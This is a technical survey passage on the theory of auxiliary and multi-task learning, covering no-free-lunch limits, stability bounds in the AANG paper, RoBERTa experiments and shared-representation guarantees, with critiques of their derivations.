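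With $m$ end-task examples as well, the best rate that any learner can guarantee is the rate for $n^{1/\rho} + m$ end-task examples. The larger of those two numbers is at least half their sum, so a learner who knew which data set was worth more could discard the other and lose little. With a single auxiliary task, a learner who doesn't know $\rho$ can do almost as well. It keeps every classifier whose training error on the end task is statistically indistinguishable from the lowest, and from these it picks the one with the lowest training error on the auxiliary task. The end-task labels limit the harm from a misleading auxiliary task, even when $\rho$ is infinite.

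### Many auxiliary tasks

With many auxiliary tasks, it can greatly worsen performance, as Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) proved in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*. They assume that all $N$ auxiliary tasks and the end task share the same best classifier, which seems to favour the learner. The tasks differ only in their exponents, and each auxiliary task supplies $n$ examples.

The result depends on label noise, summarised by a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A classifier with excess risk $\mathcal{E}$ can disagree with the best one on at most a constant times $\mathcal{E}^\beta$ of the inputs. In general, excess risk falls as $n^{-1/(2-\beta)}$. At $\beta = 1$ this rate is $1/n$, and a classifier with nearly the lowest error must give nearly the same answers as the best one. At $\beta = 0$, excess risk may fall only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, because two classifiers can have almost equal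 error and still disagree widely when many labels are close to coin flips.

The theorem applies when $\beta$ is below 1, $n$ is below $2/\beta - 1$ and $N$ is large enough. Under these conditions, no learner that isn't given the exponents can guarantee a better rate than $m^{-1/(2-\beta)}$, which the $m$ end-task examples give alone. A learner that is given the ranking of the tasks by exponent can reach any desired accuracy with the same auxiliary data.

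In the proof, the learner only has to find the right label for a single input $x$. A few benign tasks contain only $x$, always with the right label, so each of their data sets consists of $n$ copies of $x$ with identical labels. The noisy tasks are far more numerous. They rarely contain $x$, and its label there is right only slightly more often than wrong. Noisy tasks sometimes produce $n$ identically labelled copies of $x$ by chance, and nearly half of these data sets have the wrong label. With enough noisy tasks, the data sets with the wrong label can by chance outnumber those with the right label, even when the benign ones are counted.

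The restriction on $n$ comes from the number of these accidents. For fixed $n$, this number is proportional to $N^{1 - n\beta/(2-\beta)}$, where $N$ is now the number of noisy tasks, so it grows with $N$ only if $n < 2/\beta - 1$. At $\beta = 0.5$, this allows at most two examples per task. Hanneke and Kpotufe therefore left open whether a learner could identify the good tasks with larger data sets.

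### More examples for each task

Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, proved that a limit of this kind holds for any number $n$ of examples per task. A simpler case in the paper gives the intuition. One task out of $N$ has labels that are right slightly more than half the time, and the labels in all the others are coin flips. The margin above half is $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, large enough that a learner told which task is informative errs with probability at most $\delta$. Any learner that isn't told errs with probability at least about 15% once $N \ge \delta^{-8}$, whatever $n$ is. With so many uninformative tasks, some will look as biased as the informative one by chance, in both directions. However, the margin shrinks as $n$ grows, so a wrong guess matters less and less, and Hanneke and Xu note that this case alone doesn't rule out reaching the best worst-case rate.

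Their main theorem has two types of auxiliary task, fair and noisy, and again everything depends on the label of one input $x$. Choosing the wrong label costs $\epsilon$ in a fair task and $\epsilon_0$ in a noisy one:

$$\epsilon = \left(\frac{1}{n\sqrt{N}}\right)^{1/(2-\beta)}, \qquad \epsilon_0 = \left(\frac{1}{nN}\right)^{1/(2-\beta)}$$

In a fair task, $x$ appears with probability proportional to $\epsilon^\beta$, and its label is right with probability $\tfrac12 + c\,\epsilon^{1-\beta}$ for a constant $c$. Noisy tasks follow the same formulas with the smaller $\epsilon_0$ in place of $\epsilon$. This removes the perfect labels that made benign tasks recognisable in larger samples. The end task is identical to the fair tasks and has no examples of its own.

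The proof assigns each task to one of the types at random, so that about $t^* = \sqrt{N\,n^{n\beta/(2-\beta)}}$ of them are fair. It then compares the probability of all the data under each of the two possible right labels. If $N \ge n^{n\beta/(1-\beta)}$, the two distributions are so similar that no test can reliably tell them apart. Any learner without further knowledge then picks the wrong label with some constant probability, so its expected excess risk is at least of order $\epsilon$. A learner that knows which tasks are fair can pool only those, which lowers the excess risk by a further factor of order $\exp(-n^{n\beta/(2(2-\beta))})$.

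| | Hanneke and Kpotufe | Hanneke and Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Examples per auxiliary task, $n$ | Fewer than $2/\beta - 1$ | Any number |
| Auxiliary tasks required | At least exponential in $n$ | At least $n^{n\beta/(1-\beta)}$ |
| Separate end-task examples | Any number $m$ | None |
| Lower limit on excess risk without further knowledge | Order $m^{-1/(2-\beta)}$ | Order $(n\sqrt{N})^{-1/(2-\beta)}$ |
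| Does the limit fall as tasks are added? | No | Yes |

The newer theorem thus covers larger data sets but establishes a milder failure. At $\beta = 0.5$ and $n = 10$, it requires ten billion auxiliary tasks. Ignoring constants, the lower limit on excess risk is then about 0.0001, compared with about 0.000008 for the best worst-case rate with known exponents. Ten examples from a single fair task would give about 0.2, so a learner that cannot tell the tasks apart may still gain much from them. Hanneke and Xu show that, with the minimum number of tasks the theorem requires, pooling all the data comes within a logarithmic factor of the lower limit.

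More data per task can still help despite the theorem. For every sample size $n$ per task, there is a number of tasks $N$ large enough that the good ones can't be identified from the data, but that number grows faster than exponentially in $n$. If $N$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, the theorem eventually stops applying. When $N$ is at most a power of $\log n$, pooling is nearly optimal. The range between these extremes is an open problem.

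Pooling also fails when one task has clearly informative labels and the number of coin-flip tasks is large relative to $n$. The random labels then overwhelm the informative ones, and the error from pooling does not fall. On the same data, Hanneke and Xu's procedure, which keeps only the classifiers consistent with every data set taken separately, has error of order $1/n$.

### Where the missing knowledge can come from

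Hanneke and Kpotufe show that a learner can achieve the best worst-case rate, up to logarithmic factors, by knowing only how the tasks rank by exponent, not the exponents themselves. The learner starts with data from the closest task, then pools the closest two, and so on. For each pool it keeps the classifiers that the data do not rule out, and at the end it returns one that it kept every time. It therefore needs only $N+1$ pools, rather than a search over more than $2^N$. The ranking can be approximate, because swapping tasks with similar exponents does little harm. When data drift slowly over time, for example, ranking them by age may be good enough.

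No ranking is needed when $\beta = 1$, because pooling everything is then nearly optimal. Pooling also works reasonably well at any noise level if a fixed share of all the examples comes from close tasks. The impossible cases arise only when the labels are noisy ($\beta < 1$) and a large majority of the tasks are distant.

Theories of shared representations assume that the tasks have a common structure, such as a small set of features that every task uses, but don't require one classifier to be best for all of them. The learner then needs the auxiliary data only to identify the features, and uses the end-task labels to learn how to combine them. A shared representation wouldn't help in the constructions above, where the only thing to learn is the label of one input.

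Held-out end-task labels are a sufficient remedy with one auxiliary task, but they can fall short with many. The limit in Hanneke and Kpotufe's theorem holds even though the learner has $m$ end-task labels. With these labels, the learner can avoid doing much worse than it would on the end task alone, but there may be too few to sort the auxiliary tasks. With 139 test citations and a standard error of about four percentage points, an engineer can detect an auxiliary task that lowers the score by twenty points, but cannot rank fifty tasks that differ by one point each.

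### What this implies for language tasks

The no-free-lunch theorems imply very little about a typical pair of language tasks. They concern large collections of tasks, and a learner with one auxiliary task can adapt. They also prove only that some bad collection exists, not how common such collections are. They matter more to someone choosing among thousands of data sets of unknown quality, because collecting more data sets doesn't remove the need to know which ones are relevant.

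A more basic problem with applying these measures of distance to language tasks is that both $\Delta$ and $\rho$, like the regression with a single coefficient vector, require one predictor that can be applied to both tasks. Book reviews and clothing reviews meet this requirement, but predicting masked words and classifying citations do not, so the exponent is undefined for that pair. A theory of such pairs would have to describe what the shared body learns.

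Large networks are a problem for these guarantees even when both tasks have the same labels, because the guarantees hold for every classifier in $H$, including ones that training would never produce. If $H$ is flexible enough, it contains a network that classifies every book review correctly but misclassifies every clothing review that could not also be a book review. That network makes the transfer exponent infinite, even though ordinary training on book reviews may produce a classifier that works well on clothing. To explain such transfer, a theory must account for which networks training finds, so some later theories measure the distance between tasks by the gradients of their losses.

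## Auxiliary tasks and the stability of training

When two tasks share a network, both losses have gradients with respect to its parameters, even if one task is predicting masked words and the other is classifying citations. In *AANG*, Dery and colleagues use these gradients to bound the generalisation gap of joint training. They propose that an auxiliary task helps by making training more stable, so that the final model depends less on any single end-task example. The idea resembles variance reduction, but it analyses the updates SGD makes and does not require a linear model or a single predictor for both tasks.

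### The distance between gradients

*AANG* takes its measure of distance from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Fine-Tuning by Better Leveraging Pre-Training Data*. Let $f_e(\theta)$ and $f_a(\theta)$ be the end-task and auxiliary losses at parameters $\theta$. The gradient distance is the smallest $\Delta$ for which

$$\|\nabla f_a(\theta) - \nabla f_e(\theta)\| \le \Delta \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

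(It is unrelated to the divergence $\Delta$ between inputs in the domain-adaptation bound.)

Sequential training shows what such a number is good for. At the minimum of the auxiliary loss the auxiliary gradient is zero, so the end-task gradient there has length at most $\Delta$. In a bowl-shaped loss, a short gradient means that the minimum is close, and Liu, Xu and colleagues bound the excess risk of the pre-trained model by a constant times $\Delta^2$. After fine-tuning on $n$ end-task examples, their bound is of order $\log(n\Delta^2)/n$, in which the distance matters much less. With 1,688 examples, raising $\Delta$ from 1 to 10 multiplies the first bound by 100 and the second by only 1.6. (The formula breaks down when $n\Delta^2$ is below 1, because the logarithm is then negative and an excess risk cannot be.)

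Dery and colleagues describe this as a result about training error and say that no one had studied how auxiliary tasks affect generalisation error. They misread the result, which concerns excess risk and therefore performance on new examples.

Liu, Xu and colleagues also bound the error of joint fine-tuning, in which the end task has weight $\alpha$ and reused pre-training examples have weight $1-\alpha$. The bound is of order

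$$\frac{\alpha \log(n\Delta^2/\alpha)}{n} + (1-\alpha)\,\delta^2$$

where $\delta^2$ is the largest expected squared difference between the end-task gradient and the gradient on a reused example. Reusing examples shrinks the first term and adds the second, so it pays only when the examples are close to the end task. Their experiments on image classification fit this. They reused 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while fine-tuning on eight smaller data sets. With a network pre-trained on ImageNet's labels, random classes raised average accuracy from 78.98% to 79.32%, and classes chosen for similarity raised it to 80.15%. Very dissimilar classes pushed accuracy below that of plain fine-tuning. However, the experiments measured similarity between image features, not between gradients.

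### Why stability limits the gap

Suppose an engineer trains a model, swaps one training citation for another, and trains again. If the procedure is stable, the two models have nearly the same losses. Formally, a training procedure $A$ is $\epsilon$-uniformly stable if, for all training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example and for every example $z$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S); z) - \ell(A(S'); z)\big] \le \epsilon$$

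Here $A(S)$ is the model trained on $S$, and the expectation is over the randomness in the training procedure, such as the order in which it draws examples.

The expected generalisation gap is then at most $\epsilon$, as Hardt, Recht and Singer show in *Train faster, generalize better*. Take a training example $z_i$ and a fresh example $z_i'$ from the same source, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the training set with $z_i'$ in place of $z_i$. The model $A(S^{(i)})$ has trained on $z_i'$, just as $A(S)$ has trained on $z_i$. Since the two examples are interchangeable, the expected loss of $A(S^{(i)})$ on $z_i'$ equals the expected training loss of $A(S)$ on $z_i$. This gives

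$$\text{expected gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S); z_i') - \ell(A(S^{(i)}); z_i')\big]$$

Each term compares two models on the same example, and their training sets differ in one place, so no term exceeds $\epsilon$.

### From one task to two

To bound the stability of SGD, Hardt, Recht and Singer run it on $S$ and $S'$ with the same random choices and track the distance $\delta_t$ between the two sets of parameters after $t$ steps. They assume that the loss is $L$-Lipschitz, which means that its gradients have length at most $L$. The losses of the two final models then differ by at most $L\delta_T$. They also assume that the loss is $\beta$-smooth, so that gradients at two points differ by at most $\beta$ times the distance between the points. The argument has three parts:

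1. Until SGD first draws the example that differs, the two runs are identical and the distance is zero.
2. When both runs draw the same example, a step of size $\alpha$ multiplies the distance by at most $1+\alpha\beta$.
3. When SGD draws the example that differs, the runs may move in opposite directions, which adds at most $2\alpha L$.

SGD draws the differing example with probability $1/n$ at each step. If the step size at time $t$ is at most $c/t$, the largest steps usually come before the runs separate. Adding up the growth over $T$ steps shows that the gap is at most of order $T^{\beta c/(\beta c+1)}/n$.

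Dery and colleagues adapt this to two tasks. At each step, SGD picks the end task with probability $\lambda_e$ or the auxiliary task with probability $\lambda_a = 1-\lambda_e$, and draws one of its examples. The average update points in the same direction as in joint training with an auxiliary weight of $\lambda_a/\lambda_e$. With $N_e$ end-task examples, the probability of drawing the one that differs between the two training sets falls from $1/N_e$ to $\lambda_e/N_e$, so the two runs separate later and that example pushes them apart less often.

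The second part of the argument also changes. When both runs draw the same example, the distance grows on average by a factor of at most $1+\alpha(\lambda_e\beta_e+\lambda_a\beta_a)$, where $\beta_e$ and $\beta_a$ are the smoothness constants of the two losses. This contains no distance between tasks. Dery and colleagues derive an alternative that uses smoothness only for the smoother loss, $f_1$. For the other loss, $f_2$, they compare the gradients at the two runs' parameters $w$ and $w'$ by going through $f_1$:

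$$\|\nabla f_2(w') - \nabla f_2(w)\| \le \|\nabla f_2(w') - \nabla f_1(w')\| + \|\nabla f_1(w') - \nabla f_2(w)\| \le \Delta + 2L$$

### The theorem and its two prescriptions

Their Theorem 4.1 uses this alternative. For losses between 0 and 1, it states that

$$\epsilon_{\text{gen}} \lessapprox \Delta^{1/(q+1)} \left(\frac{\gamma T}{N'}\right)^{q/(q+1)}, \qquad q = c\lambda^*\beta^*, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\lambda_e}{r_e}$$

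| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\epsilon_{\text{gen}}$ | Generalisation gap on the end task |
| $\Delta$ | Gradient distance between the tasks |
| $\beta^*$ | The smaller of $\beta_e$ and $\beta_a$ |
| $\lambda^*$ | Probability of sampling the task with smoothness $\beta^*$ |
| $T$ | Number of SGD steps |
| $c$ | Constant that limits the step sizes, which never increase and are at most $c/t$ at step $t$ |
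| $N_e$, $N_a$, $N'$ | Numbers of end-task examples, auxiliary examples and all examples |
| $r_e$ | End-task share of the examples, $N_e/N'$ |
| $\gamma$ | Sampling ratio: how often SGD picks the end task, relative to its share of the examples |

Dery and colleagues use the formula to recommend choosing auxiliary tasks closer to the end task and using more auxiliary data. Closer tasks should give a smaller gap because $\Delta$ has a positive exponent, and more data should do the same because $N'$ is in the denominator.

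A footnote adds that the second prescription holds at fixed $\gamma$, and this condition changes its meaning. Substituting the definitions of $\gamma$ and $r_e$ gives

$$\frac{\gamma T}{N'} = \frac{\lambda_e T}{N_e}$$

The amount of auxiliary data cancels, leaving the average number of times that SGD draws each end-task example. Adding auxiliary text without changing $\lambda_e$ therefore leaves the bound unchanged. Keeping $\gamma$ fixed while $N'$ grows tenfold requires cutting $\lambda_e$ to a tenth of its value, which improves the bound because the model trains less on labelled citations. At $\lambda_e = 0$ the bound is zero, since a model that never trains on a labelled citation cannot overfit to one. Dery and colleagues point out that the training error would then be large, which is the usual problem with bounding only the gap between training and test error.

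### What the approximate inequality hides

As printed, the bound is also zero when $\Delta = 0$, which can't be right. If the auxiliary task is a second batch of labelled citations, the two tasks have the same expected loss, so $\Delta$ is zero. But a model trained on both batches can still do better on its training examples than on new ones.

The appendix to *AANG* contains the full bound. After the same cancellation it reads

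$$\epsilon_{\text{gen}} \le \left(1+\frac{1}{q}\right)\left(\frac{2\lambda_e L^2 c}{N_e-\lambda_e} + \rho L c\right)^{\frac{1}{q+1}} \left(\frac{\lambda_e T}{N_e}\right)^{\frac{q}{q+1}}$$

with a choice between two pairs of values:

- with $\Delta$: $q = c\lambda^*\beta^*$ and $\rho = (1-\lambda^*)(\Delta+2L)$
- without $\Delta$: $q = c(\lambda_e\beta_e+\lambda_a\beta_a)$ and $\rho = 0$

In the first pair, $2L$ is added to $\Delta$, so the bound doesn't vanish for identical tasks. The appendix drops the $2L$ by assuming that $\Delta$ is much larger than $2L$. But the theorem already assumes that neither gradient is longer than $L$, so they differ by at most $2L$, and the simplified formula describes a case that cannot arise. Since $\Delta + 2L$ lies between $2L$ and $4L$, replacing the most distant possible task with an identical one reduces the bound by at most half.

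The proof compares two gradients of $f_2$, each of length at most $L$, so they differ by at most $2L$ and the $\Delta$ term is unnecessary. Replacing $\Delta+2L$ with $2L$ tightens the bound and removes task similarity from it, so the first prescription does not follow from the theorem.

Applying the triangle inequality differently would give the prescription some support. Going from $\nabla f_2(w')$ to $\nabla f_1(w')$, then to $\nabla f_1(w)$ and finally to $\nabla f_2(w)$ shows that the first and last gradients differ by at most $2\Delta + \beta^*\delta_t$, and the $\Delta$ term now vanishes when the two tasks have identical gradients. This bound helps when one loss is much smoother than the other. But SGD steps use single examples, so $\Delta$ would have to bound the difference between gradients on individual examples, which vary far more than their averages.

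The second pair of values gives a simpler result, almost exactly the single-task bound multiplied by $\lambda_e$, with the average smoothness in place of $\beta$. The table compares the versions of the bound for invented values: 1,688 end-task examples, $L=1$, $c=0.01$, a smoothness of 200 for the end task, and 33,760 steps. Joint training splits the steps equally between the two tasks, so SGD draws each end-task example ten times on average. Except in the last row, the auxiliary loss is as smooth as the end-task loss.

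| Training | Version of the bound | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| End task alone | Single task | 0.25 |
| Joint, most distant possible task ($\Delta=2$) | With $\Delta$ | 0.89 |
| Joint, identical gradients ($\Delta=0$) | With $\Delta$ | 0.63 |
| Joint, any equally smooth task | Without $\Delta$ | 0.13 |
| Joint, constant auxiliary loss | Without $\Delta$ | 0.015 |

Here the version without $\Delta$ is much tighter. It halves the single-task bound whatever the auxiliary task is, so random labels would give the same bound as useful ones. A constant auxiliary loss gives the lowest bound. Its gradient is zero, so half of the steps leave the network unchanged. All of these numbers are upper limits, and the true gaps could come in a different order.

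If auxiliary tasks helped mainly because the network trained on each end-task example fewer times, shuffling the auxiliary labels should have preserved much of the benefit. In Caruana's small networks, shuffling removed all of it.

Even in a corrected theorem, $\Delta$ would be an awkward measure, because it has to bound the difference between the tasks' gradients at every parameter setting, including those that training never reaches. In linear regression with squared loss, two tasks with the same inputs have gradients that differ by a constant, so $\Delta$ is finite. If one task's inputs vary more than the other's, the difference grows without limit as the coefficients move away from zero, and $\Delta$ is infinite. Separate heads are also a problem, because each loss has zero gradient with respect to the other task's head. $\Delta$ is therefore positive even for two tasks whose gradients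 on the shared body point in the same direction, and for two copies of the same task with separate heads.

### The AANG algorithm

The AANG algorithm generates auxiliary tasks and learns how to weight them. It builds each task from four choices: which text to use, how to corrupt it, which surrounding words the model can see, and what to predict. One combination gives RoBERTa's masked-word task, and others give tasks that nobody had tried. At each training step, the algorithm samples a few of these tasks and trains the model on them together with the end task.

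The theorem's best weights depend on $\Delta$, $L$ and the smoothness constants, which Dery and colleagues call hard to estimate, so the algorithm learns its weights from validation data. It raises the weight of auxiliary task $k$ when the inner product $g_k \cdot g_{\text{val}}$ is positive, where $g_k$ is the task's gradient and $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of the end-task loss on validation examples. A positive inner product means that a small training step on the task also lowers the validation loss. Tasks that share a choice, such as the same kind of corruption, share part of their weight, so the algorithm can update a task's weight even when it hasn't just sampled that task.

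Dery and colleagues justify this rule by the first prescription, because the squared distance between two gradients is

$$\|g_k - g_{\text{val}}\|^2 = \|g_k\|^2 + \|g_{\text{val}}\|^2 - 2\,g_k\cdot g_{\text{val}}$$

and a larger inner product lowers the last term. It need not lower the distance, though. If both gradients have length 1 and point the same way, the inner product is 1 and the distance is 0. Tripling the length of $g_k$ raises the inner product to 3 and the distance to 2. The rule makes sense as a direct attempt to lower validation loss, with or without the theorem.

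### Experiments with RoBERTa

Dery and colleagues first made the case for joint training in *Should We Be Pre-training?*, where they compared it with sequential training on three small tasks: classifying the reasons for citations, the relations between terms in scientific papers, and the interactions between chemicals and proteins. All methods started from the smaller version of RoBERTa and used masked-word prediction as the auxiliary task. The scores are F1 averaged over ten random seeds.

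| Method | Auxiliary text | Citations | Relations | Chemicals and proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | None | 66.0 | 78.0 | 82.1 |
| Sequential | Task's own text | 67.7 | 79.5 | 82.2 |
| Joint, fixed weights | Task's own text | 70.5 | 80.8 | 84.3 |
| Sequential | Own text and 10 times as much from the field | 69.1 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| Joint, fixed weights | Own text and 10 times as much from the field | 71.6 | 81.0 | 83.8 |
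| Sequential | Own text and about 10,000 times as much from the field | 73.8 | 80.0 | 87.2 |

When joint and sequential training used the same text, joint training did better on every task. When sequential training used about a thousand times more text from the field, it did clearly better than joint training on chemicals and proteins and slightly better on citations. Stability bounds of this kind don't account for where fine-tuning starts, so they don't explain why more pre-training text raised the last score by nine points.

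*AANG* (2022) used the same model with two more tasks, detecting partisan news articles and the stance of tweets. The training sets had between 515 and 4,169 examples. These are results for a small model of its time. The average scores over the five tasks, which mix accuracy and F1, were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 77.97 |
| Sequential training on the task's own text | 78.72 |
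| Joint training, 24 auxiliary tasks with fixed weights | 81.07 |
| Joint training, masked words only, adaptive weights | 81.12 |
| Joint training, 24 auxiliary tasks with adaptive weights | 82.21 |

Joint training accounts for most of the improvement. Twenty-four tasks with fixed weights did no better than the masked-word task alone with an adaptive weight. The full algorithm gained another 1.1 points over the masked-word task alone, but this is weak evidence. The experiments used three seeds, and none of the paired tests between the best multi-task and best single-task methods reached significance at the 5% level. More than half of the 1.1 points came from the citation task, which has 139 test examples. The partisan-news test set has only 65 articles, so the full algorithm's score of 98.46% means one mistake.

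Dery and colleagues also tried external data on the citation task. They added 16 auxiliary tasks based on computer science papers, with ten times as much text as the task itself. The score rose only from 73.26 to 73.70. They suggest that the larger set of tasks was harder to search and that making up for this would take much more text. Under the bound, there is no reason to expect a gain from extra text alone, because the amount of auxiliary data cancels out.

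The theorem also fits the main experiments badly. It assumes that replacing an end-task example does not change the auxiliary data. But all 24 auxiliary tasks use the citation passages, so replacing a citation changes the auxiliary examples made from it. If SGD draws passages equally often for both tasks, it draws the altered passage with probability $1/N_e$ at each step, as it would without an auxiliary task, so the auxiliary task does not reduce this probability to $\lambda_e/N_e$. The experiments also trained on weighted sums of losses with AdamW, a more elaborate optimiser than plain SGD.

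Dery and colleagues measured neither stability nor $\Delta$. They reported test scores without training scores, so the generalisation gap, which the theorem is about, is also unknown. A direct test would be to replace one labelled citation, retrain with the same seed, and check whether the losses change less with the auxiliary task than without it. Repeating this with shuffled auxiliary labels would show whether the content of the task matters.

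### Later work on stability

Fu, So and Collier (2023), in *A Stability Analysis of Fine-Tuning a Pre-Trained Model*, give a different stability argument for sequential training, in which the starting point does matter. If $w_0$ is the pre-trained network and $w_*$ the best fine-tuned one, removing one of $n$ training examples moves the result of fine-tuning by at most a constant times

$$\frac{\sqrt{\|w_0 - w_*\|}}{n}$$

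Moving the starting point four times closer therefore halves the bound. To move it closer, Fu and colleagues first train the model to predict masked words in the task's own text, then fine-tune it on the labels. They report that this and two other methods significantly stabilised fine-tuning across 11 data sets.

The proof requires the loss on every example to be zero at $w_*$ and to curve upwards in every direction from it. A network with a hundred million parameters and a few outputs cannot meet this condition, because its parameters can move in many directions that barely change the outputs. The experiments of Fu and colleagues also address a different kind of instability. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) explains that "instability" in the fine-tuning literature usually means that accuracy varies between runs on the same data with different random seeds. Uniform stability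 concerns the effect of changing the data, averaged over seeds. A method could make accuracy similar across seeds and still leave the model heavily dependent on individual examples, so these experiments don't test the bound in *AANG*.

Chen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning*, study algorithms that change the task weights during training to find steps that improve every task at once. They find that these adaptive weights can lead to worse performance on new data than fixed weights, and that the speed at which the weights change governs the trade-off between improving every task at once and performing well on new data. The result doesn't carry over directly to AANG, whose weights serve a single end task, but it shows that adaptive weights can themselves cause instability.

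The older stability bounds for neural networks can grow exponentially with the number of steps unless step sizes shrink as $c/t$, and shrinking them this way makes training very slow. Chen, Fernando and colleagues also avoid this requirement by measuring how close training comes to a point where no step improves every task, instead of measuring the loss. Their guarantee therefore applies to more realistic training, but it does not bound the test error on an end task. In *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (2026), Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella still call the mechanisms of auxiliary learning poorly understood, and their own explanation gives gradient noise a central role.

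## Shared representations and task diversity

In the best-developed theory of what a shared body learns, the body is the part of the model that needs the most examples to train. The auxiliary tasks have enough examples to train it, so the end task's few labels are only needed to train a head.

The idea goes back to Baxter. Once the body is trained, only the head remains to be chosen, so the body amounts to a learned hypothesis space. Baxter assumed that tasks are drawn at random from one environment, which limits what theorists can prove. As Du, Hu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, a 2016 bound by Maurer and colleagues contains a term of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ auxiliary tasks, however many examples each task has. In some environments no faster rate is possible, because a random sample of tasks may miss something that a future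 task needs. This is discouraging for anyone with a few large auxiliary data sets, so Du and colleagues dropped the random draw and assumed instead that the available tasks together use all the features.

### The cost of a body and the cost of a head

In the linear version of the theory, each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. The body is a matrix $B$ that turns the input into $k$ features, and each task $t$ has its own head $w_t$, a list of $k$ numbers. Labels follow

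$$y = w_t^\top B^\top x + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise. The learner first chooses one matrix and $T$ heads to minimise the total squared error on the auxiliary tasks. It then discards the heads, freezes the matrix and fits a new head to the end-task examples by least squares. Du and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected excess risk on the end task is at most a constant times

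$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{dk\,\log(\kappa n)}{c\,nT} + \frac{k+\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right)$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ | Input dimensions | 1,000 |
| $k$ | Shared features | 10 |
| $T$ | Auxiliary tasks | 100 |
| $n$ | Examples per auxiliary task | 1,000 |
| $m$ | End-task examples | 100 |
| $\sigma^2$ | Variance of the label noise | 1 |
| $\kappa$ | Largest variance of the auxiliary inputs in any direction, divided by the smallest | 1 |
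| $c$ | Coverage: in every direction, the auxiliary inputs vary at least $c$ times as much as the end-task inputs | 1 |

Counting coefficients explains both terms. Least squares with $p$ coefficients and $N$ examples has an excess risk of about $\sigma^2 p/N$ when $N$ is much larger than $p$. The body has $dk$ coefficients, which are fitted using all $nT$ auxiliary examples, and the new head has $k$ coefficients, which are fitted to $m$ examples. The auxiliary heads add about $k/n$, which is at most $k/m$ if each auxiliary task has at least as many examples as the end task. Learning the end task alone means fitting $d$ coefficients to $m$ examples.

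Ignoring constants and logarithms, the body term in the example is $10{,}000/100{,}000 = 0.1$ and the head term is $10/100 = 0.1$, for a total of 0.2. With the end task alone, the total is $1{,}000/100 = 10$.

This fifty-fold advantage is misleading. Least squares has no unique solution with 1,000 coefficients and 100 examples, and always predicting zero would beat an excess risk of 10. If the noise-free labels also have variance 1, predicting zero has an excess risk of 1, and well-tuned ridge regression reduces it to about 0.95, so a more realistic comparison is 0.2 against 0.95. The 0.2 is still optimistic, because the logarithm alone would multiply the body's term by about seven. The theorem also requires $n$ to be much larger than $d$, and here they are equal.

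With 10,000 examples per auxiliary task, the body's error falls to 0.01 and the total error to 0.11. More auxiliary data would barely help, because the head's error depends only on end-task labels. Collecting more end-task labels wouldn't reduce the error in a frozen body. By the same count, training on the end task alone catches up at about 9,900 end-task examples in the original example. An engineer with that many labels would probably fine-tune the body too, which this analysis doesn't cover.

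### What counts as diverse

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extend the argument to other losses and to nonlinear bodies. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of possible bodies, $\mathcal F$ the set of possible heads, and $C(\cdot)$ a measure of complexity, roughly the number of free parameters. If all tasks draw inputs from the same distribution and the true body and heads belong to these sets, the excess risk is at most of order

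$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal H)+T\,C(\mathcal F)}{nT}} + \sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal F)}{m}}$$

The new quantity $\nu$ measures task diversity. To define it, let $h$ be the true body and $f_t$ the true head of task $t$. The shortfall of another body $h'$ on that task is the extra loss that remains after fitting the best possible head to it:

$$s_t(h') = \min_{f\in\mathcal F}\mathbb E\big[\ell(f(h'(x)),y)\big] - \mathbb E\big[\ell(f_t(h(x)),y)\big]$$

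Let $s_{\text{aux}}(h')$ be the average shortfall on the auxiliary tasks, and $s_{\text{end}}(h')$ the largest shortfall on any end task under consideration. The auxiliary tasks are $(\nu,\epsilon)$-diverse if every $h'$ in $\mathcal H$ satisfies

$$s_{\text{end}}(h') \le \frac{s_{\text{aux}}(h')}{\nu} + \epsilon$$

Auxiliary training can only make $s_{\text{aux}}$ small. Diversity is the assumption that turns this into a guarantee for the end task.

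A small example shows how the guarantee can fail. Take three independent inputs $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a body that can pass any two of them to the heads. The true features are $x_1$ and $x_2$, but every auxiliary label is a multiple of $x_1$, and the end-task label is $x_2$. A body that passes on $x_1$ and $x_3$ fits every auxiliary task perfectly, so $s_{\text{aux}} = 0$. Its features carry no information about the end-task label, so the best head always predicts zero and $s_{\text{end}} = 1$. No value of $\nu$ satisfies $1 \le 0/\nu + \epsilon$ unless $\epsilon$ is at least 1. Even unlimited auxiliary data can't distinguish this body from the right one, and with the body frozen, more end-task labels don't help either. Ordinary regression on the three inputs would learn the end task from a few examples, so training on the auxiliary tasks has caused negative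 transfer.

Now suppose that of 100 auxiliary tasks, one has the label $x_2$ and the other 99 have the label $x_1$. The bad body's average shortfall is 0.01, so with $\epsilon = 0$, $\nu$ can be at most 0.01, and the bound multiplies the body's error by 100. With linear heads, $\nu$ is essentially the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $w_t w_t^\top$. If the heads have length 1, the eigenvalues sum to 1, so $\nu$ is at most $1/k$ even when the tasks spread evenly over the features. Du and colleagues assume this even spread, so $\nu$ doesn't appear in their bound.

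The theorem's generality makes its guarantee much weaker. For logistic regression with the dimensions of the earlier example and heads of length 1, the bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues is about 11 without its constants. The corresponding bound for the end task alone is about 3.2, and always giving both classes equal probability has a loss of only 0.69. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing useful at these sizes, although it does describe how fast the error should fall once there is far more auxiliary data.

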